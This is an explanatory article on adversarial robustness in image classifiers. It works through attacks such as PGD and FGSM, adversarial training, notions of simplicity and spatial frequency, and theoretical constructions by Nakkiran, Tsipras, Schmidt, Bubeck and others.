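# Adversarial robustness, simplicity and spatial frequency in image classifiers

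## What are adversarial perturbations, simple classifiers and spatial frequencies?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of example images correctly. Such networks often label new images accurately and usually tolerate random noise. They can still fail when someone who knows the network makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the image, called an adversarial perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple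 attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. Another explanation, based on spatial frequency, is that networks may rely on fine patterns that people barely notice and attackers can easily disturb. "Robust", "simple" and "frequency" each have several meanings in this literature, and some of the apparent disagreements come from mixing these meanings.

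### Three ways to count errors

Take an image x with correct label y, a classifier f, and a perturbation Δ added to the pixels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest Δ the adversary may use. Nakkiran defines three losses, each a probability of error over images drawn from the task:

- The standard loss is the probability that f(x) ≠ y.
- The noise-robust loss is the probability that f(x + Δ) ≠ y when Δ is random, with every perturbation inside the budget equally likely.
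- The adversarial loss is the probability that at least one Δ inside the budget gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y.

Standard accuracy is one minus the standard loss, and robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial loss. The noise-robust loss averages over perturbations, while the adversarial loss takes the maximum. If, for every image, one in a million allowed perturbations fools the classifier, the noise-robust loss is one in a million and the adversarial loss is 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point geometrically, noting that the inputs a classifier gets wrong can fill a tiny share of a high-dimensional space and still lie close to most points in it. It presents this as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

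### Norms and a four-pixel example

A perturbation budget limits the size of a perturbation, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an adversary with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change on one pixel or spread it over many. Robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average when the tests covered several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone.

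A two-by-two image can show how an attack works. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, with mid-grey at 0. Read row by row, the class A image is (0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25), and the class B image is its negative. The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (1, −1, −1, 1), adds up the results and outputs A if the total is positive. The totals are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so the standard loss is zero.

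With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1, the adversary can change each pixel by at most 0.1. On the A image, it lowers the two pixels with positive weight by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1. Each change lowers the total, which drops by 0.4, and the classifier outputs B. For any linear rule, the worst possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random noise with the same budget mostly cancels out, so uniform noise flips the output in only 1 draw out of 24. This classifier's noise-robust loss is therefore about 4%, and its adversarial loss is 100%.

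No such formula gives the worst perturbation for a neural network, so attackers have to search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. Then it repeats. With steps of 0.04 on the A image, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.04 and then to −0.12. The third step would move each pixel 0.12 from its starting value, so PGD cuts the change back to 0.1 and the total settles at −0.2.

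The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of the full size ε. It does just as well on a linear rule, but a network's slope changes along the way, so a single step can miss a successful perturbation. Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network they had trained to resist attack and an ε of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A reported robust accuracy is thus an upper bound, since a failed attack does not show that no successful perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and the clustering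 is good evidence for this but not proof.

### Why noise tolerance says so little

The difference between the effects of an attack and random noise grows with the number of pixels. If all weights have the same size, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the typical shift from random noise grows in proportion to √n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with equal-sized weights the worst-case shift is 96 times the standard deviation of the shift from uniform noise with the same budget.

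The argument extends beyond linear rules. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. The proof requires the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, to be nearly flat near the image, and the estimates fitted the networks they tested. If the adversary is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m). An adversary confined to one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which can still be too small to see.

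*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to other norms and noted an exception. A linear rule that uses a single pixel has no such gap under ℓ∞, because noise cannot cancel across pixels. The gap is normal for rules that combine many inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the penalty for random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the penalty for adversarial ones does not.

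### Adversarial training

Standard training chooses weights that make the average loss on unperturbed images small. Adversarial training chooses weights that make the average worst-case loss small, which Mądry and colleagues write as a minimum over weights of the expected maximum loss over perturbations. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD, updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and attacks the next batch using the updated weights. Each batch needs a new attack because a perturbation that fooled the classifier before an update may no longer fool it afterwards. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within the budget of 8.

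The four-pixel classifier shows the effect. Use the perceptron rule, an old training method that adds a misclassified A image to the weights, subtracts a misclassified B image, and otherwise does nothing. On clean images the weights never change, since the classifier makes no errors. On attacked images it does. The attacked A image is (0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15), and adding it twice gives the weights (1.3, −0.5, −0.5, 1.3). The total for the clean A image is now 0.5, the strongest attack can remove only 0.36, and the classifier withstands it. Training has moved weight from the contrast between neighbouring pixels to overall brightness, which differs more between the two classes. (The numbers were chosen to make this possible. If the images had differed only in the contrast, no classifier could have been robust at this budget.)

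### What "simple" can mean

At least five meanings are in use.

A classifier can be simple in several senses. It can belong to a restricted class of functions, usually the linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. It can require only a short computation. Nakkiran uses linear classifiers in one of his constructions and a limit on running time in another. A classifier can also have few parameters, or adjustable weights, and experimenters usually vary this number when they discuss a network's capacity. It can be compressible, so that a much shorter description reproduces nearly the same behaviour. Finally, it can be smooth, so that its output changes slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant, which is the output's greatest rate of change anywhere, measures smoothness.

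A classifier can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose every pixel of an image is either −1 or 1, and the correct label depends on which value is more common.

| Classifier | Linear | Computation | Parameters | Compressible | Smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the pixels | yes | short | none to learn | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum with random weights | yes | short | one per pixel | hardly | yes |
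| Round each pixel to −1 or 1, then add | no | short | none to learn | yes | no, it jumps when a pixel crosses zero |
| Report whether the number of bright pixels is odd | no | short | none to learn | yes | no, every flipped pixel reverses it |
| Very wide network that always gives one answer | yes, trivially | long | millions | yes | yes |

The third row is Nakkiran's example of a robust nonlinear classifier. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so an adversary limited to such perturbations cannot change the classifier's output. This classifier is more complex than the plain sum in the first sense, but it takes hardly any longer to run.

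How much a small Lipschitz constant protects an image depends on the image's margin M, the distance between its score and the threshold. If the score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, where L is the Lipschitz constant, no perturbation shorter than M/L can change the label. In the original four-pixel example, M is 0.2 and L is 2, so M/L is 0.1, and a perturbation of exactly that length does reach the boundary. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both M and L by ten, which changes neither M/L nor the classifier's decisions.

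Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, observed that researchers had not agreed on whether robustness requires smoother functions or more complex ones. The rounding classifier suggests that it can require both. Its score stays constant around every real image by changing in jumps in the regions between them, and no linear score can jump.

### Frequencies within an image

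Any greyscale image is a sum of wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds them. For an N × N image X it computes

F(u, v) = Σ X(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels (m, n), and u and v count the cycles that the wave completes down and across the image. The size of F(u, v) gives the strength of that wave and its complex angle gives the position. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly, and for a colour image the same calculation applies to each colour channel.

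The Fourier transform of a constant 8 × 8 image has one nonzero entry, at (0, 0). A broad stripe that fades from bright to dark and back once across the image has an entry at one cycle, plus a mirror-image entry that appears because the image is real-valued. Giving the stripe hard edges adds entries at three cycles, because sharp edges need high frequencies. A checkerboard of single pixels, which alternates as fast as the grid allows, has one entry at (4, 4), the highest frequency in both directions.

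Filtering means deleting some entries and transforming back. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) defines a low-pass filter of bandwidth B as one that keeps a B × B square of entries around the lowest frequency. Its high-pass filter keeps a square of the same width around the highest. If the three example images are added together, a low-pass filter of bandwidth 3 returns the constant and the gradual stripe, and a high-pass filter of bandwidth 3 returns the checkerboard. Both filters would remove one-pixel-wide vertical stripes, which have the highest frequency across the image and zero frequency down it. The meaning of "high-frequency" therefore depends on the shape of the filter, which varies between papers.

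The discrete cosine transform (DCT), used in JPEG compression, also breaks an image into frequencies, but it uses real-valued cosines and counts in half-cycles. The Fourier transform treats the image as if it repeated in every direction. If an image is bright on the left and dark on the right, this creates an artificial edge where the copies meet, which adds spurious high frequencies. The DCT avoids this by treating the image as if it were mirrored at its borders. A single frequency in one transform can be spread over several in the other. For example, the 8 × 8 checkerboard is one Fourier wave, but the highest-frequency DCT pattern holds only about two-thirds of the checkerboard's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values).

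Natural images have most of their energy at low spatial frequencies. Yin and colleagues found this by averaging the Fourier spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite the usual rule that a wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to its frequency. By that rule, a wave of 16 cycles has 1/16 of the amplitude of a one-cycle wave and 1/256 of its energy. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, but Yin and colleagues call it a high-frequency disturbance because they use the term relative to natural images.

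### Frequencies of a function

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish image frequency, which concerns how brightness changes from pixel to neighbouring pixel, from response frequency, which concerns how a classifier's output changes as the whole image changes. Response frequency, which other papers call "function frequency", is a property of a function over the space of all possible images, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Nobody can compute the full Fourier transform of this function, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sampled it along lines by gradually blending one image into another and recording how rapidly the network's output fluctuated.

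They also wrote down a function in which both frequencies appear:

S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf⟨X, V⟩)).

Here X is the image, V is a fixed pattern of length 1, ⟨X, V⟩ measures how much of that pattern the image contains, and α sets the height of the wave. The spatial frequency is that of V, and the function frequency is f. The two can vary independently. If V is a checkerboard and f is small, the spatial frequency is high but the function frequency is low, so the output changes slowly as the checkerboard grows stronger. When V is a constant image and f is large, the output swings up and down as the image brightens slightly, because the function frequency is high even though the spatial frequency is low.

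Much of the confusion concerns spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions first. The name comes from Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a network fitting sin(x) + sin(2x) matches sin(x) early and adds sin(2x) later. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still describes the effect as a fact about the components of the target function. This does not imply that networks first learn the coarse shapes in photographs, which would be a claim about V, not f. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, report that this misconception is widespread. They say the spatial frequencies a network learns first depend on the dataset. Low spatial frequencies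 dominate most natural image datasets, so networks often do learn those first, even though this doesn't follow from spectral bias.

Function frequency is related to robustness. Xu and colleagues note that a function with strong high-frequency components can change its output sharply after a small change to a pixel, as happens with adversarial examples. Rahaman and colleagues connect the two for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their bound on the strength of the network's Fourier components includes the Lipschitz constant. But low function frequency doesn't guarantee robustness. The original four-pixel classifier is linear, so its score doesn't oscillate. Its weights (1, −1, −1, 1) form a checkerboard, the highest spatial frequency a two-by-two image can hold, and changing each pixel by 0.1 was enough to make it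 misclassify an image.

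## Can a task have a simple accurate classifier but no simple robust one?

Some tasks, at least artificial ones, have a simple accurate classifier but no simple robust one. Nakkiran constructed two such tasks in 2019. In both, a simple classifier has low standard loss and is robust to random noise, but every simple classifier has high adversarial loss. A more complex classifier has low adversarial loss. "Simple" means linear in the first task and fast to run in the second.

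### Construction 1: many weak pixels

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An image has n pixels, and each pixel independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single pixel predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but a large number of pixels together predict it with high accuracy. The linear classifiers here have a threshold of zero, so they output the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels.

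Multiplying pixel i by the label gives zᵢ, which is 1 if the pixel agrees with the label and −1 if it doesn't. A linear classifier is right whenever its weighted sum of the zᵢ is positive. The mean of zᵢ is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. Nakkiran writes 0.01, a small error that carries over into the theorems, so the figures below use 0.02 and differ a little from the published ones.

When n = 100,000 and the classifier adds up all the pixels with equal weight, the sum of the zᵢ has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. The classifier errs only when the sum falls more than six standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in eight billion images. The general proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent, bounded terms strays far from its mean. Here it gives a standard loss of at most exp(−0.0002n), so the loss shrinks exponentially as the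 number of pixels grows.

If every pixel receives independent random noise, uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, the mean of the sum stays at 2,000 and its standard deviation rises only to about 329, so the classifier still misclassifies fewer than one in a billion images.

An adversary with the same budget, ε = 1/2, pushes every pixel away from the label. This moves the sum by 50,000, from about 2,000 to about −48,000, and the classifier fails on practically every image. Even at ε = 0.025, the adversary can move the sum by 2,500, which fools the classifier on about 94% of images.

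Other weights might do better, so Nakkiran proves a bound that holds for every linear classifier. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

1. The strongest attack lowers the weighted sum by ε‖w‖₁, as in the four-pixel example. The classifier withstands it only if the weighted sum of the zᵢ is greater than ε‖w‖₁.
2. The mean of that weighted sum is at most 0.02‖w‖₁. To withstand the attack, the sum must therefore exceed its mean by at least (ε − 0.02)‖w‖₁.
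3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²‖w‖₁² / 2‖w‖₂²).
4. Since ‖w‖₁ is never smaller than ‖w‖₂, the probability is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2).

At ε = 1/2 the last expression is about 0.89, so every linear classifier has an adversarial loss of at least 11%, however many pixels the image has. The bound is this weak because it must also hold for classifiers that use only one pixel, for which ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are equal. A one-pixel classifier withstands the attack, since a change of 1/2 cannot make a 1 negative, but it is wrong 49% of the time even without an attack.

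The proof works only when ε is above 0.02. Nakkiran states the theorem for every ε between 0.01 and 1, but it is false between 0.01 and 0.02. At ε = 0.015, for example, the adversary can reduce the mean of 2,000 by only 1,500, and the adversarial loss of the plain sum goes to zero as n grows.

The bound does not limit the nonlinear classifier from the earlier table, which rounds each pixel to −1 or 1 before adding them up. For any ε below 1, its adversarial loss equals the standard loss of the plain sum, about one in eight billion.

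### The trade-off among linear classifiers

In practice, adversarial training often lowers standard accuracy. Construction 1 reproduces this effect among linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, so each one sums k of the pixels and ignores the rest. Using more pixels lowers the standard loss but gives the adversary more pixels to perturb.

For these classifiers ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂² both equal k, so step 3 above limits the robust accuracy to exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The standard loss is at least 0.49ᵏ, because the classifier is certainly wrong when all k pixels disagree with the label. Both expressions are some number raised to the power k, so each is a fixed power of the other:

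exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2) = (0.49ᵏ)^γ, where γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)).

The robust accuracy, 1 − AdvLoss, is at most the left side, and the right side is at most StdLoss^γ. Putting these together gives Nakkiran's trade-off theorem:

AdvLoss + StdLoss^γ ≥ 1.

At ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16. A classifier in this family with a standard loss of 1% then has an adversarial loss of at least about 52%, since 1 − 0.01^0.16 ≈ 0.52.

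The true losses are much worse than the theorem guarantees, because k pixels almost never all disagree with the label. The true losses at ε = 1/2 are as follows.

| Pixels added up | Standard loss | Adversarial loss guaranteed by the theorem | True adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 11% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 11% | 87% |
| 101 | 42% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| 13,500 | 1% | 52% | almost 100% |
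| 100,000 | about 1 in 8 billion | 97% | almost 100% |

Going from one pixel to three raises standard accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers robust accuracy by 38 points. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the budget shrinks. At ε = 0.1, a standard loss of 1% guarantees an adversarial loss of only about 2%, although the actual adversarial loss is again close to 100%. The theorem proves that a trade-off exists but doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

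### Construction 2: an easy but fragile feature

Nakkiran points out that Construction 1 is a weak argument for complexity, because the robust classifier is the simple one with a rounding step in front, and rounding works only because the pixels are binary. Construction 2 shows that the robust classifier can be exponentially more complex.

Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that turns z into a single bit. The label is g(z), and the image is the list (ε·g(z), z). If ε = 0.1, z = 101 and g(101) = 1, the image is (0.1, 1, 0, 1). A classifier that only checks whether the first coordinate is above zero always gets the label right, so its standard loss is zero.

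The adversary can lower the first coordinate by ε whenever the label is 1, which makes that coordinate 0 on every image. The classifier then receives (0, 1, 0, 1) and has to compute g(101). Nakkiran calls the first coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature. A standard classifier can use it to predict the label without computing g, but a robust classifier has to compute g.

How hard that is depends on g. A function is average-case hard for a given running time if every program within that time, given a random z, gets g(z) wrong almost half the time. This is stronger than worst-case hardness, which allows a program to succeed on most inputs. We can prove that average-case hard functions exist without any unproven assumption, because a random function is average-case hard with high probability. If we fix a program and then choose each value of g by tossing a coin, the program will almost certainly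 agree with g on very nearly half of the 2ⁿ inputs. There are few enough programs of moderate size that, for most choices of g, none of them does noticeably better.

"Moderate" here can mean a size and running time of up to 2^(cn) for some small constant c, which is still exponential in n. So any classifier within this limit has an adversarial loss close to 50%. The limit cannot cover every exponential, because a robust classifier can round the bits to recover z and look up g(z) in a table of about 2ⁿ entries. With n = 100 the table has about 10³⁰ entries, while the standard classifier reads one number.

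Nakkiran allows any ε below 1 in this version, but rounding works only for ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the adversary can set every bit to 1/2, so no classifier can recover z.

The simple version has two flaws as a model of images. Its first coordinate is unlike the others, and random noise damages that coordinate. Uniform noise with budget ε makes any threshold on it misclassify at least 25% of images when the two labels are equally common. The full version encodes the label in the relation between coordinates and repeats it many times.

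For each i from 1 to n, it draws two random numbers aᵢ and bᵢ between 0 and 1 and stores the pairs (aᵢ, aᵢ + 2ε·g(z)) and (bᵢ, bᵢ + zᵢ/2). Numbers above 1 wrap around, so 1.1 becomes 0.1. Each coordinate by itself is uniform between 0 and 1, so it carries no information. The members of each a-pair are equal or 2ε apart depending on the label, and the members of each b-pair are equal or 1/2 apart depending on the bit zᵢ.

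The simple classifier measures the circular distance within each a-pair, which is the shorter way around the circle, and outputs 1 if any pair is at least 2ε apart. Nakkiran's formula uses a difference modulo 1, which taken literally fails under noise. If the label is 0 and noise makes the difference slightly negative, it wraps around to almost 1 and the classifier wrongly outputs 1. Noise can change a circular distance by at most 2ε, so pairs that were equal before the noise never exceed the threshold. If the label is 1, each pair exceeds the threshold with probability 1/2, so the probability that none of the n pairs does is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20.

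The adversary adds ε to the first member of each a-pair and subtracts ε from the second whenever the label is 1. This makes the members of every a-pair equal, and since aᵢ was random, the a-pairs now contain no information about the label. If a fast classifier still did well, anyone could compute g(z) quickly by choosing random numbers, building the perturbed image for z and running the classifier on it. Building the image doesn't require knowing g(z), because the perturbed a-pairs look the same whatever the label is. Since g is hard to compute, no such classifier can exist. The slow classifier still works if ε is below 1/8, because the adversary then changes the distance in a b-pair by less than 1/4, so equal pairs remain closer together than half-turn pairs.

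This proof is incomplete unless perturbations also wrap around, so that a value pushed past 1 comes back at 0. With ordinary numbers, some label-1 pairs have one value near each end of the scale and differ by 1 − 2ε, for example 0.95 and 0.15 when ε = 0.1. No allowed perturbation brings them close together, and no label-0 pair is ever so far apart. At ε = 0.1 this happens in a fifth of the pairs, so with many pairs a very fast classifier could be robust by looking for a large difference. Wrapping repairs the theorem but treats black and white as neighbouring shades. The simple version avoids this problem and is enough to prove the exponential gap.

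### When the task itself forces the trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offered a different explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a task in which every classifier, simple or complex, must trade standard accuracy for robustness. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.93% and lowered standard accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%.

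The label y is again 1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number such as 3/√d. The average of these weak features predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so an adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label. The adversary can't flip the first feature, because that would take a change of 2.

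In some images, the first feature points to 1 and the weak features point to −1. Without an attack, the true label of such an image is −1, because the weak features are correct and the first feature is wrong, as it is 5% of the time. Under attack, the true label is 1, because the attack has reversed the weak features and the first feature is correct, as it is 95% of the time. The classifier sees the same input in both cases. If it answers 1, it is wrong in the first case and right in the second, which is 19 times as common. When all the features agree, the same reasoning applies with the odds reversed. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the standard error rate. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

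The mechanism resembles Construction 1, since both standard classifiers pool many weak features that an adversary can shift together, but the noise differs. If the pixels of Construction 1 followed bell curves with means of 0.02 and −0.02, an adversary with ε = 0.02 could move both classes to a mean of zero, and no classifier could beat guessing. Because the pixels are binary, the gap between −1 and 1 is wide enough for rounding to undo the adversary's shift. So the same trade-off among linear classifiers can come from the task or from the restriction to linear classifiers, and we can't tell which from the trade-off alone.

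### When data runs short

A simple robust classifier may exist but take more examples to find than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes centred on an unknown vector θ and its negative. The vector has d coordinates of typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For robustness at a constant ε, about √d examples are enough, and any learning method with fewer than roughly √d/log d does little better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

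Suppose d = 10,000 and ignore the constants. The noise is then about 10 per coordinate, so if a classifier uses a single example as its weights, those weights are mostly noise. On a new, unperturbed image, the noise largely cancels. But the adversary's power depends on the sum of the absolute weights, where nothing cancels, so the noise makes this sum about ten times larger than it would be without noise. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 1, which makes the classifier robust to a small constant ε.

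The second task in the same paper has binary pixels that agree with an unknown pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no linear classifier is robust on this task once ε exceeds 3τ. Rounding the pixels first restores robustness for any ε below 1, and a single training example is enough to learn the classifier. Construction 1 is the same task with a known pattern and τ = 0.01. Nakkiran uses it to show which classifiers can be robust at all, whereas the earlier paper studied how many training examples robustness requires.

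Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in practice. An adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. The network had enough capacity to be robust on the images it had seen, which counts against the simplest version of the capacity explanation. Robustness on unseen images could still require a more complex function.

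Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed that much of the additional data needed for robustness can be unlabeled, because checking whether a prediction is stable under perturbation doesn't require the correct label. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in similar Gaussian and binary tasks, more data can widen the gap in standard error between adversarially trained and ordinary models. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a stronger result than a √d gap. For any number of examples, there is a family of tasks in which one coordinate again reveals the label, so a perfectly accurate linear classifier is easy to learn. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but every learning method given that many examples averages less than 51% robust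 accuracy.

These results are compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which proves that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The worst-case number of examples depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class of classifiers is, which for linear classifiers is about the number of inputs d. In the Gaussian task, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, both below the roughly d examples that the worst case can require. The family in *Intriguing Properties* changes with the number of examples, so its VC dimension can grow too.

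The method behind the new theorem also bears on simplicity, because the classifier it produces usually lies outside the original class. Hanneke and Shaeiri train many classifiers from the class, each on a random half of the examples, and combine their predictions by vote. They cite an earlier proof that for one class of VC dimension 1, no method restricted to the class can learn robustly, so in general a method must be able to go outside the class. They compare the vote to a larger model but claim no formal equivalence.

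### When finding the classifier is the hard part

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, attributed the difficulty to the computation that learning requires. Their two classes look like the same Gaussian cloud except along a few hidden directions, where they occupy separate regions far enough apart for a robust classifier. The classes' averages, variances and many higher moments still match the Gaussian exactly, so most measurements don't distinguish them. As in Construction 2, an additional coordinate differs slightly with the label, and an adversary can erase that difference.

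About d examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding it is difficult. Bubeck and colleagues consider learners that use only slightly inexact averages over the data, a model that covers gradient descent and many other standard methods. Such a learner needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of d. Once someone knows the hidden directions, the robust classifier is quick to run. It measures the image along each direction and counts which class's regions the results fall in. The classifier is simple in Construction 2's sense, even though it is hard to learn.

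*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a version based on cryptography. It uses a pseudorandom function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Each input starts with its label, which a simple classifier can read but an adversary can erase. The rest of the input encodes a random string x and the bit F(x), flipped if the label is 1. An error-correcting code lets a decoder recover both even after an adversary flips an eighth of the encoded bits. Someone with the key can then compute F(x) and check whether the stored bit was flipped. Once the label is erased, a learner without the key can do no better than guessing. In an earlier cryptographic construction by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, the fast robust classifier could withstand only a constant number of flipped bits.

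Replacing F with an average-case hard function g is alone enough to change the robust classifier from hard to find to hard to run. No key exists, and even someone who knows everything about the task has no fast robust classifier. This is essentially Construction 2 with a code in place of rounding, and Degwekar and colleagues' paper merges two earlier manuscripts, one of them Nakkiran's.

The remedies differ just as sharply.

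| Task | Is there an accurate and robust classifier? | What would provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | no | nothing |
| Schmidt and colleagues, Gaussian version | yes, a linear one | more examples |
| Bubeck and colleagues | yes, a fast one | far more training time, or the hidden directions |
| Degwekar and colleagues, with a key | yes, a fast one | far more training time, or the key |
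| Construction 1 | yes, a rounded sum | a nonlinear classifier |
| Construction 2 | yes, a slow one | exponentially more time per image, or a huge table |

Real image classifiers could suffer from several of these problems at once. Nakkiran notes, for example, that gradient descent might be too weak to find a robust network and might also produce networks too simple to be robust.

### From artificial tasks to photographs

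Each of these proofs constructs a task where an explanation holds, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that it applies to natural images. Nakkiran claims only this possibility for the capacity explanation, and says the hard functions in Construction 2 are unlikely to appear in nature. A milder version, using a function that is hard only for neural networks of a given size, is more plausible, but nobody has identified such a function in photographs. Whether ordinary training picks up fragile features when robust ones are also available is a separate, empirical question.

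Construction 1 has a more natural mechanism, since real classifiers probably do combine many weak cues. Its weakness is that it counts only linear classifiers as simple. A neural network can do the rounding with two ReLU units per pixel. For ε = 1/2, the expression ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1 restores any perturbed pixel to its original value of −1 or 1. Applying the same two units to every pixel takes only a handful of weights. So the construction shows that linear classifiers are too simple to be robust on this task, but gives little reason to think that modern networks are too.

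Schmidt and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. A fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. If robust classification of colour photographs requires additional complexity, that complexity is something other than thresholding. Nakkiran cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks could be more robust, which is consistent with the capacity explanation but doesn't show what the networks use the extra capacity for.

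There is some evidence against the computational explanation for natural images. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse and is a basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if classifying images produced one, and suggest that researchers may not have found the right algorithm. However, their argument uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, and it treats a week of training and a thousand years of training alike if both count as polynomial time. It also does not apply to Construction 2, where no fast robust classifier exists. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes an efficient algorithm from earlier work that comes close to the accuracy of the best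 linear classifier while keeping few inputs near the decision boundary.

The capacity explanation also assumes that an accurate and robust classifier exists, which Nakkiran supports by noting that people appear to be one. This is good evidence that robust vision is possible at roughly human accuracy, but weaker evidence that it is possible at the accuracy machines reach. Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. If so, classifiers may have to give up robustness to gain the last few points of accuracy, and the task itself would cause part of the trade-off.

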